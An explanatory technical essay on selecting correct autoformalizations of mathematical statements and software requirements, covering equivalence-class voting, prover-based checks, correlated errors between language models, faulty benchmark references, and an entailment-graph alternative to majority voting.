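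This step also removes most of the statement's content. The formalization "4 = 4" gives t = 4 − 4 = 0, so it is grouped with outputs 2 and 3, even though it contains nothing of the original problem. Li, Wu and colleagues give this as an example that symbolic equivalence can't separate. Any other true equation between fixed numbers, such as "2 + 2 = 4", would also be grouped with them.

If the conclusion isn't a numerical comparison ("n is even", for example), the program pairs variables whose names take the fewest character changes to match, and tries only the few best pairings. One of the paper's examples says that 4 raised to the sum of five positive integers is divisible by 2. One candidate calls the integers a, b, c, d and e, and another calls them x, y, z, u and v. Any of the 120 pairings works here because the order of a sum doesn't matter. (Both candidates omit the requirement that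 the integers be positive, so both are false, since 4⁰ is 1, which isn't divisible by 2.) When the order does matter, single-letter names like these don't help the program rank the pairings, and it may never try the right one.

To search for proofs, the program runs twelve Isabelle tactics. One of them, Sledgehammer, passes the goal to external provers and can run for up to five minutes. The program also calls Z3 and CVC5, which are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers that determine whether a set of formulas can all be true at once.

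### Counting the votes

Each candidate's score is the fraction of all candidates that are in its class. Finding the classes can take many comparisons, because k candidates form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 pairs for 10 candidates, 1,225 for 50 and 499,500 for 1,000. A two-way proof check needs up to two searches for each pair. Even at one second per pair, comparing all pairs of 1,000 candidates for one problem would take nearly six days on one processor.

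Equivalence is transitive, so once the program has shown that A is equivalent to B and B to C, it can skip comparing A and C. If all ten candidates are equivalent and the check confirms it each time, nine comparisons are enough. If no two match, the program has to compare all 45 pairs.

Failures don't allow the same shortcut, because the check may have missed a proof. If it links A and B but fails on A and C, it may still succeed on B and C, which would show that all three are equivalent. A program that compares each new candidate with only one member of each class is faster, but it can miss equivalences that the extra comparisons would find.

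Li, Wu and colleagues add a second score for cases like "4 = 4". A language model translates each candidate back into English. The language model BERT then turns the original and the back-translation into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity. A back-translation of "4 = 4" doesn't mention a repeating decimal, so it should score low. They warn that such vectors can fail to reflect a small change in notation that completely alters the meaning.

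The best of their three ways to combine the scores uses logarithms:

```
w · log(class score) + (1 − w) · log(similarity score)
```

Each score is first divided by its total over all candidates. With w = 0.5, the setting they chose, this ranks candidates by the product of class size and similarity. For example, a candidate with similarity 0.8 in a class of four (4 × 0.8 = 3.2) ranks above one with similarity 0.95 in a class of three (3 × 0.95 = 2.85). Within a class, similarity alone decides the ranking. Mensfelt and colleagues mention that one could also reasonably prefer the output with the simplest structure.

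If a user wants a second suggestion, the program removes the whole winning class and ranks the rest, because another wording of a rejected statement would not help.

### Gains with the models of 2024

The experiments used ten samples per problem. Li, Wu and colleagues checked the results by hand for 400 problems from MATH, a dataset of school competition problems. For the 488 problems in miniF2F, they counted a candidate as correct if the provers could show that it was symbolically equivalent to the benchmark's own Isabelle statement. The table gives the percentage of problems where the first choice was correct. The baseline is the model's own ranking of its samples.

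| Model | MATH: own ranking | MATH: largest class | miniF2F: own ranking | miniF2F: largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.1 | 26.7 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Llemma-34B | 33.4 | 41.1 | 21.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Codex | 43.8 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 41.1 |

Choosing from the largest class helped in all ten comparisons, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, although the gain for GPT-4 on MATH was only 18 problems. Adding the back-translation score raised GPT-4 to 45.3% on MATH and 43.6% on miniF2F. Keeping only the candidates that a prover could prove did much worse, at 24.5% and 24.6%.

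I'd put more weight on MATH than on miniF2F.

On miniF2F, the same kind of check selects a candidate and then grades it, so candidates worded in a way the provers handle well have an advantage both times, and a trivial statement such as "4 = 4" could count as correct. Li, Wu and colleagues also found mistakes in some of the benchmark's statements.

How much the vote helped depended heavily on the problem's difficulty, which MATH grades from 1 to 5. On the 111 problems at level 5, GPT-4 was right 24.3% of the time with or without the vote. At level 4, the vote raised its accuracy from 26.3% to 34.0%. A vote can help only if the correct candidates form the largest class, which is less likely when the model rarely gets the translation right.

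The ranking also saves work for a person who reads candidates in order until they find a correct one. With GPT-4, the combined score reduced that reading by 17.7% on MATH and 21.9% on miniF2F compared with the model's own ranking. In one case the equivalence classes exposed a labelling error, because the provers had found two candidates equivalent but the human expert had marked only one of them as correct.

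### Up to 1,000 samples in Lean

Poiroux and colleagues tried the same approach in Lean, with BEq+ as the link between candidates. They first discarded every sample that failed to type-check, then compared four ways of choosing from the rest:

- a random choice
- a majority vote, which takes the text that occurs most often
- Self-BLEU, which takes the text that shares the most wording with the other samples
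- a choice from the largest class under BEq+

The next table gives the percentage of statements that people judged correct on one half of ProofNet#, with 50 samples per exercise. It leaves out the BEq+ classes, which the group scored only automatically.

| Model | One attempt | Random after filter | Majority after filter | Self-BLEU after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
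| Llemma 7B | 8.7 | 16.9 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Llemma 34B | 16.9 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 44.8 |

For GPT-4o, nearly all the improvement came from the filter. Majority voting added only about two points, and without the filter it brought the model to just 29.5%. Voting mattered more for the Llemma models.

Some of the gain in the Isabelle results may therefore come from filtering out ill-formed candidates. A prover can't link an ill-formed statement to any other, so choosing from the largest class excludes such statements. Li, Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with a random choice among well-formed candidates, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from agreement between candidates.

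Choosing from the largest BEq+ class did no better than the two votes based on text, which need far less computing. This is disappointing for clustering by proof, but the result covers only two small models, Llama 3 8B and Llemma 7B, with at most 50 samples because the number of comparisons grows quickly. BEq+ also did the scoring, so correct choices counted as errors if it couldn't match their wording to the reference. The advantage of proof over text is that it can link different wordings, but BEq+ misses many of those pairs.

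Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one candidate is correct. The share of exercises with at least one candidate that BEq+ accepted as equivalent to the reference rose from 4.11% with one sample to 40.54% with 1,000. The second figure may be too high, because a single false acceptance among 1,000 candidates is enough for an exercise to count, or too low, because BEq+ misses some equivalences. Still, no selection method came close to it, and Poiroux and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is now finding the correct candidate among the samples.

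### When missed links split the correct candidates

Suppose a model produces eight candidates for the extreme value theorem. Five are correct but worded differently, and three are identical copies of version 3, which omits the nonemptiness condition. The check links only two of the correct ones:

| Class | Candidates | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wordings A and B | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, wording C | 1 | 1 |
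| Correct, wording D | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, wording E | 1 | 1 |
| Version 3 | 3 | 3 |

Version 3 wins, although five of the eight candidates are correct. The three copies always link, because identical texts need no proof search. Linking C and A would produce a tie, and also linking D to them would make the correct class the largest.

Low recall alone doesn't make this outcome likely, because transitivity makes up for many of the missed links. The five correct candidates form ten pairs, and a chain of links is enough to join them. Suppose the program tries every pair and the check links each one independently with a probability of 48.3%, which is BEq+'s recall on ProofNetVerif. Then at least four of the five end up in one class about 88% of the time, and the correct class wins. It ties 9% of the time and loses 3%. With BEqL's recall of 30.9%, it wins 54% of the time, ties 25% and loses 21%.

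Real misses are correlated, though. If wording E uses integers where the others use natural numbers, a check that can't convert between them will fail on all four pairs that include E. In Isabelle, the provers failed to prove statements equivalent when one wrote powers with `^` and the other with `powr`. They even failed on a pair that differed only in spacing, `4^n` and `4 ^ n`, because Isabelle inferred different number types for the two 4s.

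Drawing more samples doesn't solve this problem. If a model keeps producing the same wordings in the same proportions, 80 candidates will include 30 copies of version 3, and the largest class of correct candidates will have about 20 members.

A somewhat stronger prover may not help much either. Li, Wu and colleagues repeated their GPT-4 experiment with only two basic tactics, `auto` and `simp`, instead of the full set of provers. The average number of equivalences found per problem fell from 2.33 to 2.13, and the accuracy of the final choice hardly changed. If those averages count every link among the ten candidates, a typical problem still had more than seven equivalence classes even with the full set, and many votes must therefore have had very small margins.

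### When one wrong link merges two classes

False acceptances have the opposite effect, and transitivity makes it worse. Suppose ten candidates consist of four correct ones and two groups of three that each make a different mistake. With no errors the correct class wins by four votes to three. Now the check wrongly links one member of the first wrong group to one member of the second:

```
Correct:   A1  A2  A3  A4            4 votes
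Wrong:     B1  B2  B3 — C1  C2  C3   6 votes
```

There are nine pairs between the two wrong groups. One link is enough to merge the classes, even if the check correctly failed on the other eight pairs.

A wrong link can also join a correct class to a wrong one. If the four correct candidates are version 1 of the extreme value theorem and three others are version 4, which swaps the quantifiers, a prover that can prove both theorems may link them. The merged class then wins with seven votes, but a candidate chosen from it at random has a three in seven chance of being version 4.

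The risk of a wrong merger grows with the number of samples. Two classes with 20 differently worded members each have 400 pairs between them, and a match on any one pair can merge the classes. A program could require several matches before merging, or require each member to match most of the class. Either rule would prevent some wrong mergers but leave more correct candidates in separate classes.

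The same problem arises in removing duplicates from large datasets. *ProofEvolve* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, groups restatements of the same theorem in Lean Workbook, a collection of Lean statements. It turns off matching by embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) because chains of such matches could join distinct theorems into one cluster. It keeps stricter tests, such as identity up to variable names and a high overlap in wording. Instead of closely comparing every pair, it uses a quick search for shared fragments of text to select about 2.4 million pairs, roughly 1% of the total.

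A much stronger prover would reduce the splits but create more wrong links. Under plain provable equivalence, a prover that could settle every candidate would leave only two classes, and the vote would show only whether most candidates are true. A stricter relation, such as SemantEq or structure-aware equivalence, would avoid that, although the programs that check it also leave many equivalent pairs unlinked.

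### Clustering requirements with a solver

Clustering is easier for many software requirements, because a solver can often settle whether two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a test in which the solver looks for a situation where one formula is true and the other false. The formulas differ if it finds one and are equivalent if none exists. Every query in that study took Z3 less than a second. A definite answer that two formulas differ removes the main cause of split classes, though solvers can also fail to reach an answer on harder formulas.

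Requirements also avoid the problem that any two theorems are provably equivalent because both are true. "Every request must use an encrypted connection" holds for some systems and not for others, so for two different requirements there is usually some system that meets one but not the other.

The candidates need a common vocabulary. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows four formalizations of one question that compares Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar. The two quantities are named `relation_count_G` and `relation_count_J` in the first, `GC` and `JC` in the second, `people_genghis` and `people_caesar` in the third, and `KN` and `CA` in the fourth. The formalizations also add different numerical assumptions. A solver cannot determine that these names refer to the same things, so the roundtrip study gives the model a fixed set of declarations for each subject area.

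Acar and Goldweber do the same for safety properties of Amazon's cloud services, using declarations generated from Amazon's own descriptions of each type of resource. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the candidates, and a solver sorts them into classes of equivalent ones. For 44 of 64 properties, all the candidates were equivalent, so there was nothing to vote on. For the other 20, the candidates split into two or more classes. For one property, about whether a service keeps logs, ten candidates fell into classes of four, three, two and one.

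A program can report such a split instead of only returning the winner. One measure of the split is semantic entropy, which is 0 when all candidates are in one class and rises as they spread out. The split of four, three, two and one gives 1.846 bits, while ten separate classes would give 3.32. A high value is a reason to look at the candidates, provided that the classes reflect real differences and not missed proofs of equivalence.

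### Alternatives to a vote

Most of the published gains from clustering were measured on models from 2024 or earlier, and clustering showed no advantage over text-based voting in the Lean comparison. Several later systems choose or improve candidates in other ways.

*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) trains a model to call two tools, one that checks syntax and one that checks consistency with the source, and to revise its statement based on the results. *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) describes a method that also revises repeatedly, using feedback from theorem provers and language-model judges. The method works on whole theorems with proofs, and its reported overall score is 90.27% on miniF2F and 52.45% on ProofNet. That score combines formal validity with measures such as logical preservation, so it can't be compared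 with the accuracy figures above.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) ranks several candidate formalizations of a claim about a piece of code. It first removes those that don't compile, then runs the code on generated inputs to see which assertions fail. A language model describes each candidate in English and scores how well the description covers the original claim. The method keeps the best-scoring candidate that passed the tests and the best-scoring one that failed, because a failure may come from a bad translation or from a bug in the code. Voting for the largest group of equivalent candidates would return only one of the two.

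## Does agreement show that the formalizations are right?

Grouping candidates is useful only if candidates that agree are usually faithful to the source. The argument that they are has three premises. First, separate translators make separate mistakes, so two of them are seldom both wrong about the same sentence. Second, there are many ways to get a sentence wrong, so two wrong candidates seldom make the same claim. Third, the check links two candidates exactly when they make the same claim. If all three premises were exactly true, two linked candidates would almost always be right. In practice each premise holds only to some degree, and the value of agreement depends on how closely each one holds.

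### What agreement is worth in numbers

Suppose two candidate formalizations are both right with probability 0.6 and both wrong with probability 0.2, and only one is right with probability 0.2. When both are wrong, they make the same wrong claim half the time. A perfect check finds the pair equivalent with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and both candidates are right in 0.6/0.7 = 86% of those cases. If the two translators are equally accurate, a single candidate is right 70% of the time, so the error rate is 30% for a single candidate and 14% for candidates that agree.

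These numbers already assume that the errors are related. If two translators were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 9% of the time, and linked pairs would be right 92% of the time.

The check adds errors of its own. Let r be the share of right pairs that it links, c the chance that two wrong candidates make the same claim, and f the share of pairs with different claims that it links by mistake. Assume that it always links two wrong candidates that make the same claim. This is a pessimistic but reasonable assumption, since a simple mistake often produces identical text. Then:

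```
                              0.6 r
P(right | linked)  =  ---------------------------------
                      0.6 r + 0.2 c + (0.4 − 0.2 c) f
```

| r | c | f | Linked pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 64% |

When the check has a recall of 60%, the pairs it links are right 78% of the time, because it misses 40% of the right pairs but none of the wrong pairs that match. How often wrong candidates match each other matters even more. Even a check with low recall gives good evidence if they rarely match, but if they always do, a linked pair is right only 64% of the time, less often than a single candidate picked at random.

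Drawing more samples helps only against mistakes that vary from sample to sample. Suppose that for 90% of sentences each candidate is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, while for the remaining 10% every candidate makes the same mistake because the sentence is misleading. One candidate is then right 85.5% of the time, and two that agree are right 89% of the time. But ten that all agree are right only 84% of the time, because all ten are right on just 60% of the ordinary sentences but agree on every misleading one. A majority vote avoids this drop, but its accuracy can't exceed 90% however many samples are drawn.

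### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a component called a voter compares the programs' outputs and selects the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

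Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. They criticized the common argument that writing two versions lets testers treat any output on which both agree as correct. Two earlier experiments had judged outputs this way, so a mistake common to both versions could have gone unnoticed.

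In the researchers' own experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran one million random tests on all 27 programs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested several million times.

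Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some tests, eight programs failed at once. By a rough calculation, even if every program had failed on 1% of the tests, independent failures would produce a test that eight programs failed in only about one in 5,000 experiments of this size. Knight and Leveson rejected the model of independent failures at the 99% confidence level, in a conclusion that Ganssle quotes on his blog. They limited this conclusion to the one problem they tested. Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

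The result is mainly evidence about whether two authors go wrong on the same test, and less about whether they make the same mistake. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Two wrong launch decisions must be the same, though, because that output is either yes or no.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make mistakes on the same parts of a difficult problem, such as boundary conditions. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. The empty set in the extreme value theorem is one such boundary condition. Unclear wording probably explains less of the result, because the specification had been revised after an earlier experiment revealed its ambiguities.

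Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independent errors at the reliability life-critical software needs. An evaluator of formalizations needs much less reliability, but still has to measure how often errors coincide.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to count how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

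| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after accounting for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Adding a second strong model from another company may therefore provide less independence than one would hope. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be common to all of them.

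Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This underrated models more accurate than the one that supplied the key and overrated less accurate ones, because errors they shared with that model counted as correct. Using one model's formalizations as references for another's would have the same effect.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. In the example above, this share is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. For four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. If both candidates are still right 60% of the time and the check is perfect, agreement would be right 99% of the time at the lowest of these rates and 76% at the highest.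 The choice of models can thus matter as much as the quality of the check.

None of these rates transfers directly to formalization. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong will fairly often pick the same one by chance, whereas a sentence has countless wrong translations. But wrong translations are far from random, and two models can both drop a condition or translate word for word without it being a coincidence. In the Isabelle voting study, for example, the two candidates for the powers-of-4 problem left out the same condition. Measuring the rate for formalizations would require pairs of candidates from different models, labeled with the mistake each one makes.

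### Mistakes that come with the source, the library or the reference

Some errors are common to all translators because they come from a shared source, most obviously the English statement. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes problems in the miniF2F benchmark whose English text omits necessary information or the type of a variable. Every translator has to fill the gap, and two who fill it in the same way will agree even if the statement's author meant something else.

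The source can also be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants. (All three also worked on SemantEq.) One problem in ProverBench concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, it gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the correct formula has x and u the other way round. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, we get u = 1, so the printed formula would make √3 a power of 2 + √3, which it isn't. The corrected formula gives 1, which is (2 + √3)⁰. Careful translators would all produce the same false statement, so their agreement would be good evidence that they translated the source faithfully but no evidence that the claim is true.

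Lean's library supplies another common cause, because some familiar symbols behave differently there. Lean defines division by zero as 0, and subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. A translator who renders "subtracting one and adding it back gives n" for natural numbers would probably write:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 + 1 = n
```

In Lean this is false because the left side is 1 when n = 0. Two models that make this mistake will write the same text, so their formalizations will agree.

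Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such hazards and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs flagged 1,518 divisions with no proof that the divisor is nonzero and 796 subtractions that might stop at zero. Most of these are only warnings, and the totals count a problem once for each version that contains it. But the audit found some subtractions that had silently changed a problem's meaning. Definitions can also change a problem's meaning. An entry in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, required that no number below N be a period of a given word. Lean's simplifier could prove that some number below N was a period, presumably because 0 meets the definition, so the hypotheses contradicted each other.

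Comparing with a reference does not remove these risks. Poiroux and colleagues found that 118 of ProofNet's 371 references were faulty. If all 118 make the wrong claim, a model that translated every exercise faithfully would match at most 253 references, or 68%, while a model that had memorized the references would match all 371. A candidate is more likely to repeat a reference's mistake and therefore pass if the model saw the benchmark in training.

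Corrected references have fewer defects but can still contain some. The automatic search found one statement with a proven defect in ProofNet#, compared with five in the original. It found 13 such statements in an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F, six in a later version by the same maintainer, and none in two others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't specify which version they used, so a candidate that passes in one paper could fail in another.

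A mistake in a trusted statement can go unnoticed for a long time. The same audit describes how Aristotle, an automated theorem prover, solved number 124 in a collection of Paul Erdős's problems. The formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Experts can also be wrong about which references are faulty. The audit lists a ProofNet exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook whose reference omits the condition that the vector space V is finite-dimensional. The exercise asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of a linear map only at 0 and on which the map takes all its values. The condition is unnecessary, although the audit calls it essential, because any complement of the null space will do, and every subspace of a vector space has a complement, whatever the dimension. The reference is therefore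 true but more general than the exercise, and a candidate that kept the condition would be closer to the book.

### Making the second translation different

If common causes are the problem, the second translation should come from a different process. This is an old idea for specifications. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues mathematically compared two independent specifications, written in a formal language, to find and repair mistakes before anyone wrote the software. In another project, one person wrote the specification in three languages, and Knight and Leveson called that independence "syntactic only". Asking one model for both a Lean and an Isabelle version of a theorem has the same weakness.

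*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses redundant translations for the more modest purpose of finding ambiguous requirements. Its system, VERIMED, samples several formalizations of a requirement and uses a solver to test whether they are equivalent. If they keep disagreeing, it treats the requirement as ambiguous. The solver also supplies a concrete situation in which the readings differ, and this guides a rewording of the English. The method relies on disagreement, which the solver can prove. Agreement would not show that a requirement is unambiguous, since a model may produce the same reading every time.

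*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the second model with a fixed program that derives the readings the sentence's grammar allows. A solver then tests whether the first model's formula is equivalent to one of them. The system distinguishes a formula that matches no reading from an incomplete analysis or an inconclusive solver run. The program makes errors too, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same as the model's. Both could still miss a condition that the sentence omits, because the program derives its readings only from the sentence's grammar.

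According to *VERAFI* (2025), the earlier approach behind Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks also pairs two forms of each rule. It translates policies into formulas for a solver and stores an English version beside each formula. A reader can compare the English with the source, but if one model writes both forms, the same misreading could appear in both.

### Ordering candidates instead of counting them

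Acar and Goldweber, at Amazon Web Services, replace the vote with a method they call Entailment Graphs. A solver still groups equivalent candidates, but then it also determines which groups imply which others. This produces a graph with edges from stronger candidates to weaker ones, and the rest of the method does not depend on how many candidates each group contains.

In the earlier logging example, the ten candidates fall into groups of four, three, two and one. The requirement is that all methods in a stage of Amazon's API Gateway, a service that handles requests to other programs, must have logging enabled. Let M mean that the stage has at least one method, and L that all its methods are logged. The four candidates in the largest group are equivalent to M → L, which a stage with no methods satisfies automatically. The group of three is equivalent to M ∧ L, which requires a method to exist.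 M → L wins a vote, but AWS treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation, so enforcing M → L would let violations through.

To choose without voting, the method runs two searches along the edges. Let A be a stronger candidate, B a weaker one that A implies, S the intended meaning of the English statement, and C the background information, or context. The searches depend on these questions:

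```
Downward, from A to B:   does  B ∧ ¬A,  given C,  guarantee S ?
Upward, from B to A:     does  S,  given C,  guarantee  B → A ?
```

The downward search looks for the weakest candidates that are still sufficient for S. If A is already known to be sufficient, checking another candidate B only requires judging the situations that satisfy B ∧ ¬A, because S holds wherever A does. In the logging example, the situations that M → L allows and M ∧ L does not are exactly those with no methods. Nothing in the context supports the claim that a stage without methods meets the requirement, so the search stops at M ∧ L.

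The upward search looks for the strongest candidates that S guarantees. If S guarantees B, then it guarantees A exactly when it also guarantees B → A. Here the statement doesn't guarantee that any method exists, so the search stops at M → L. The gap between the two results is the case with no methods. The entropy of 1.846 bits shows only that the candidates disagree, whereas the gap is a formula that someone can turn into a question for whoever wrote the requirement.

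A solver can't answer these questions because S exists only in English, so a language model answers them by looking for a counterexample. If every yes it gives is correct, the candidates from the downward search are safe to enforce and those from the upward search are safe to rely on, even if the pool is poor. A mistaken no only stops a search early, which leaves a result that is stricter or less informative than it could have been. Acar and Goldweber proved these results and checked the proofs in Lean.

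Context can change the answer. Another of their examples is the statement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". The candidates combine security certificates on both sides of a connection, a signed token, a list of approved addresses, and credentials of any kind.

| Context | Weakest sufficient | Strongest necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network | certificates and token | certificates and token |
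| Trusted internal network, no compliance rules | any valid credential | a credential on each request that actually arrives |
| Regulated service, at least two layers | certificates and token, or certificates and approved address | certificates |

A vote over this pool would return the same candidate in all three contexts. The last row also shows how much depends on the model's judgement. To reach "certificates" in the right-hand column, the model has to accept that two layers of security always include certificates. But a token and an approved address seem to make two layers without them. If they do, the model was wrong to say yes, and a customer who relied on certificates would be relying on something the statement doesn't guarantee.

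### The graph against the vote

In the main test, an expert judged the formulas for the 20 AWS properties whose candidates had split into several groups. To confirm what each property allows, the researchers deployed configurations that met it and others that violated it. A formula counted as unsafe if it allowed a violation. The test included a version of the new method without the graph, and Universal Self-Consistency, which shows a model all the candidates and asks it for the most consistent one.

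| Method | Matches the expert's reference | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The vote was unsafe in 25% of cases and the graph in none, although with only 20 cases the graph's true rate could be as high as 14%. The version without the graph used the same model to judge whether each whole candidate was sufficient, and returned the weakest one that passed. With a perfect judge, both versions would give the same answer, but the model did much worse on whole candidates, which suggests that smaller questions are easier to answer correctly. In three cases its judgments were inconsistent, because it accepted a weaker candidate after rejecting a stronger one that implies it.

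Safety alone is weak evidence for the graph, since the strictest candidate is often safe. In the logging example, M ∧ L is the strictest of the four groups, so a rule that always chose the strictest would have found it without querying a model. The graph's match with the expert's reference in 18 cases is better evidence, because always choosing the strictest formula would presumably reject many configurations that the requirement allows.

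The accuracy figures leave out the 44 properties on which all candidates agreed. Every method returns the same formula for these, so they can't be used to compare methods, but they would show how often agreed formulas are right. The graph as implemented wouldn't catch a wrong formula in these cases either. In theory, its downward search starts by checking whether the strongest candidate is sufficient, but the implementation assumes that it is. When there is only one group, the implementation therefore accepts it without checking.

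This shortcut mattered in a larger study of 152 statements, made from the 64 properties and altered versions of them. In ten cases the pool contained no sufficient candidate, and the program returned a formula that was too weak. In three more, the model wrongly approved a step. Acar and Goldweber say the method should have declined to answer in the ten cases, so they call the graph safe on at least 149 of 152. If the ten weak formulas count as failures, the figure is 139, or 91%. "At least" should also be "at most", because people inspected only the 13 results that a model had flagged, and the other 139 may contain more failures.

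The vote chose something weaker than the graph's result in 24% of the 152 cases, but this is poor evidence against voting. The test only checked whether the vote's choice was weaker than the graph's own output, so joining all the candidates with "and" would have passed every time. The prompt had also asked for ten *different* formalizations, so the size of a group no longer reflected how often the model would arrive at a reading by itself.

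Two of the three confirmed errors involve one requirement and an altered copy of it. The requirement is that a setting for encryption in transit be "ENABLED". The model also allowed the lowercase "enabled", on the grounds that the statement doesn't specify the case, but Amazon's system doesn't recognize that value, so encryption would stay off. The third error was to treat "(Node.js and Python only)" as a limit on where a rule about inline code applies, when inline code works only with those two languages. The text alone allows that reading, so a second translator, human or machine, could easily have made the same error.

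The safety guarantee therefore depends on how often the model wrongly approves a step. For the 20 cases, the researchers took the expert's reference as the meaning of the statement and had a solver recheck the 30 steps the model had approved. Of these, 22 were correct and one was wrong, though the error didn't affect the final choice. The solver couldn't decide the other seven because they depended on background facts that nobody had formalized. One error in 23 decided steps is encouraging, but the sample is small.

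Asking the model several times gives less reassurance. It answered each question five times, a yes required a strict majority, and 86% of the questions got the same answer all five times. But this is again a vote among samples from one model, so it can't reveal a misreading that all five share. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the candidates and flagged the suspicious results, so one misreading could go undetected at every stage. Acar and Goldweber expect that giving the model Amazon's list of permitted values and rules about what can be deployed would have prevented the three confirmed errors, but they have not tested this.

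## Does the check remove the need for a model's or a person's judgement?

Once a program has two formal statements and a rule for accepting proofs, it can compare them without anyone's judgement. But people or models still have to supply the reference, the rule, and the labelled pairs used to measure how well the rule works. Someone also has to judge whether the formal statement matches the English, because no proof can establish that.

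Li and colleagues relate this to what Biderman and others in 2024 called "the Key Problem" of evaluating language models. Many different texts can express the same content, and the best tools for recognizing when they do are language models, the same systems being evaluated. In mathematics, proof checkers only partly solve this problem.

### Decisions that come before any proof

A reference records someone's reading of the source, and the 118 faulty references in ProofNet show how often that reading goes wrong.

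Choosing the equivalence relation also takes judgement. Li and colleagues assume that library equations preserve meaning, and they describe this as the only mathematical judgement in their definition. But their choice of the four permitted steps seems to be a judgement too. Their relation allows a statement to be rewritten as its contrapositive, while structure-aware equivalence does not, and no theorem could show which is right. Yu and colleagues present structure-aware equivalence as one of a range of possible criteria, and as an approximation of what people intend.

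One translation in *Beyond Compilation* turns on a decision of this kind. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that the map from a group G to G × H that sends x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean translation says only that the map is injective:

```
Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H)
```

The map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two model judges gave the translation 10 out of 10, while three human reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6. They disagreed about whether a property guaranteed by a type counts as stated. The same question arose over positivity in the 1983 olympiad problem, and Li and colleagues had to settle it by choosing a convention.

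The labels used to test a check depend on similar choices. In both 2026 re-audits of ProofNetVerif, language models helped screen or classify the pairs, and people made the final decisions. But people don't always agree. On a random sample of translations in *Beyond Compilation*, any two of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases they had both scored.

### Using proofs to check a model judge

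*Beyond Compilation* evaluates translations of 227 university-level statements that have no reference. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each translation from 0 to 10, and a translation passes if it compiles and both grades are at least 9. This rule agreed with the majority of the human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled translations. It matched the majority on 44 of the 46 translations it accepted but only 10 of the 13 it rejected.

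Rejections become less reliable as translators improve. GPT-5.2 also graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 that compiled. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only 4 of them. The review is weak evidence by itself, because Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations, and the same procedure had missed about one in six of the errors that people found in earlier outputs. The researchers therefore looked for evidence that Lean could verify.

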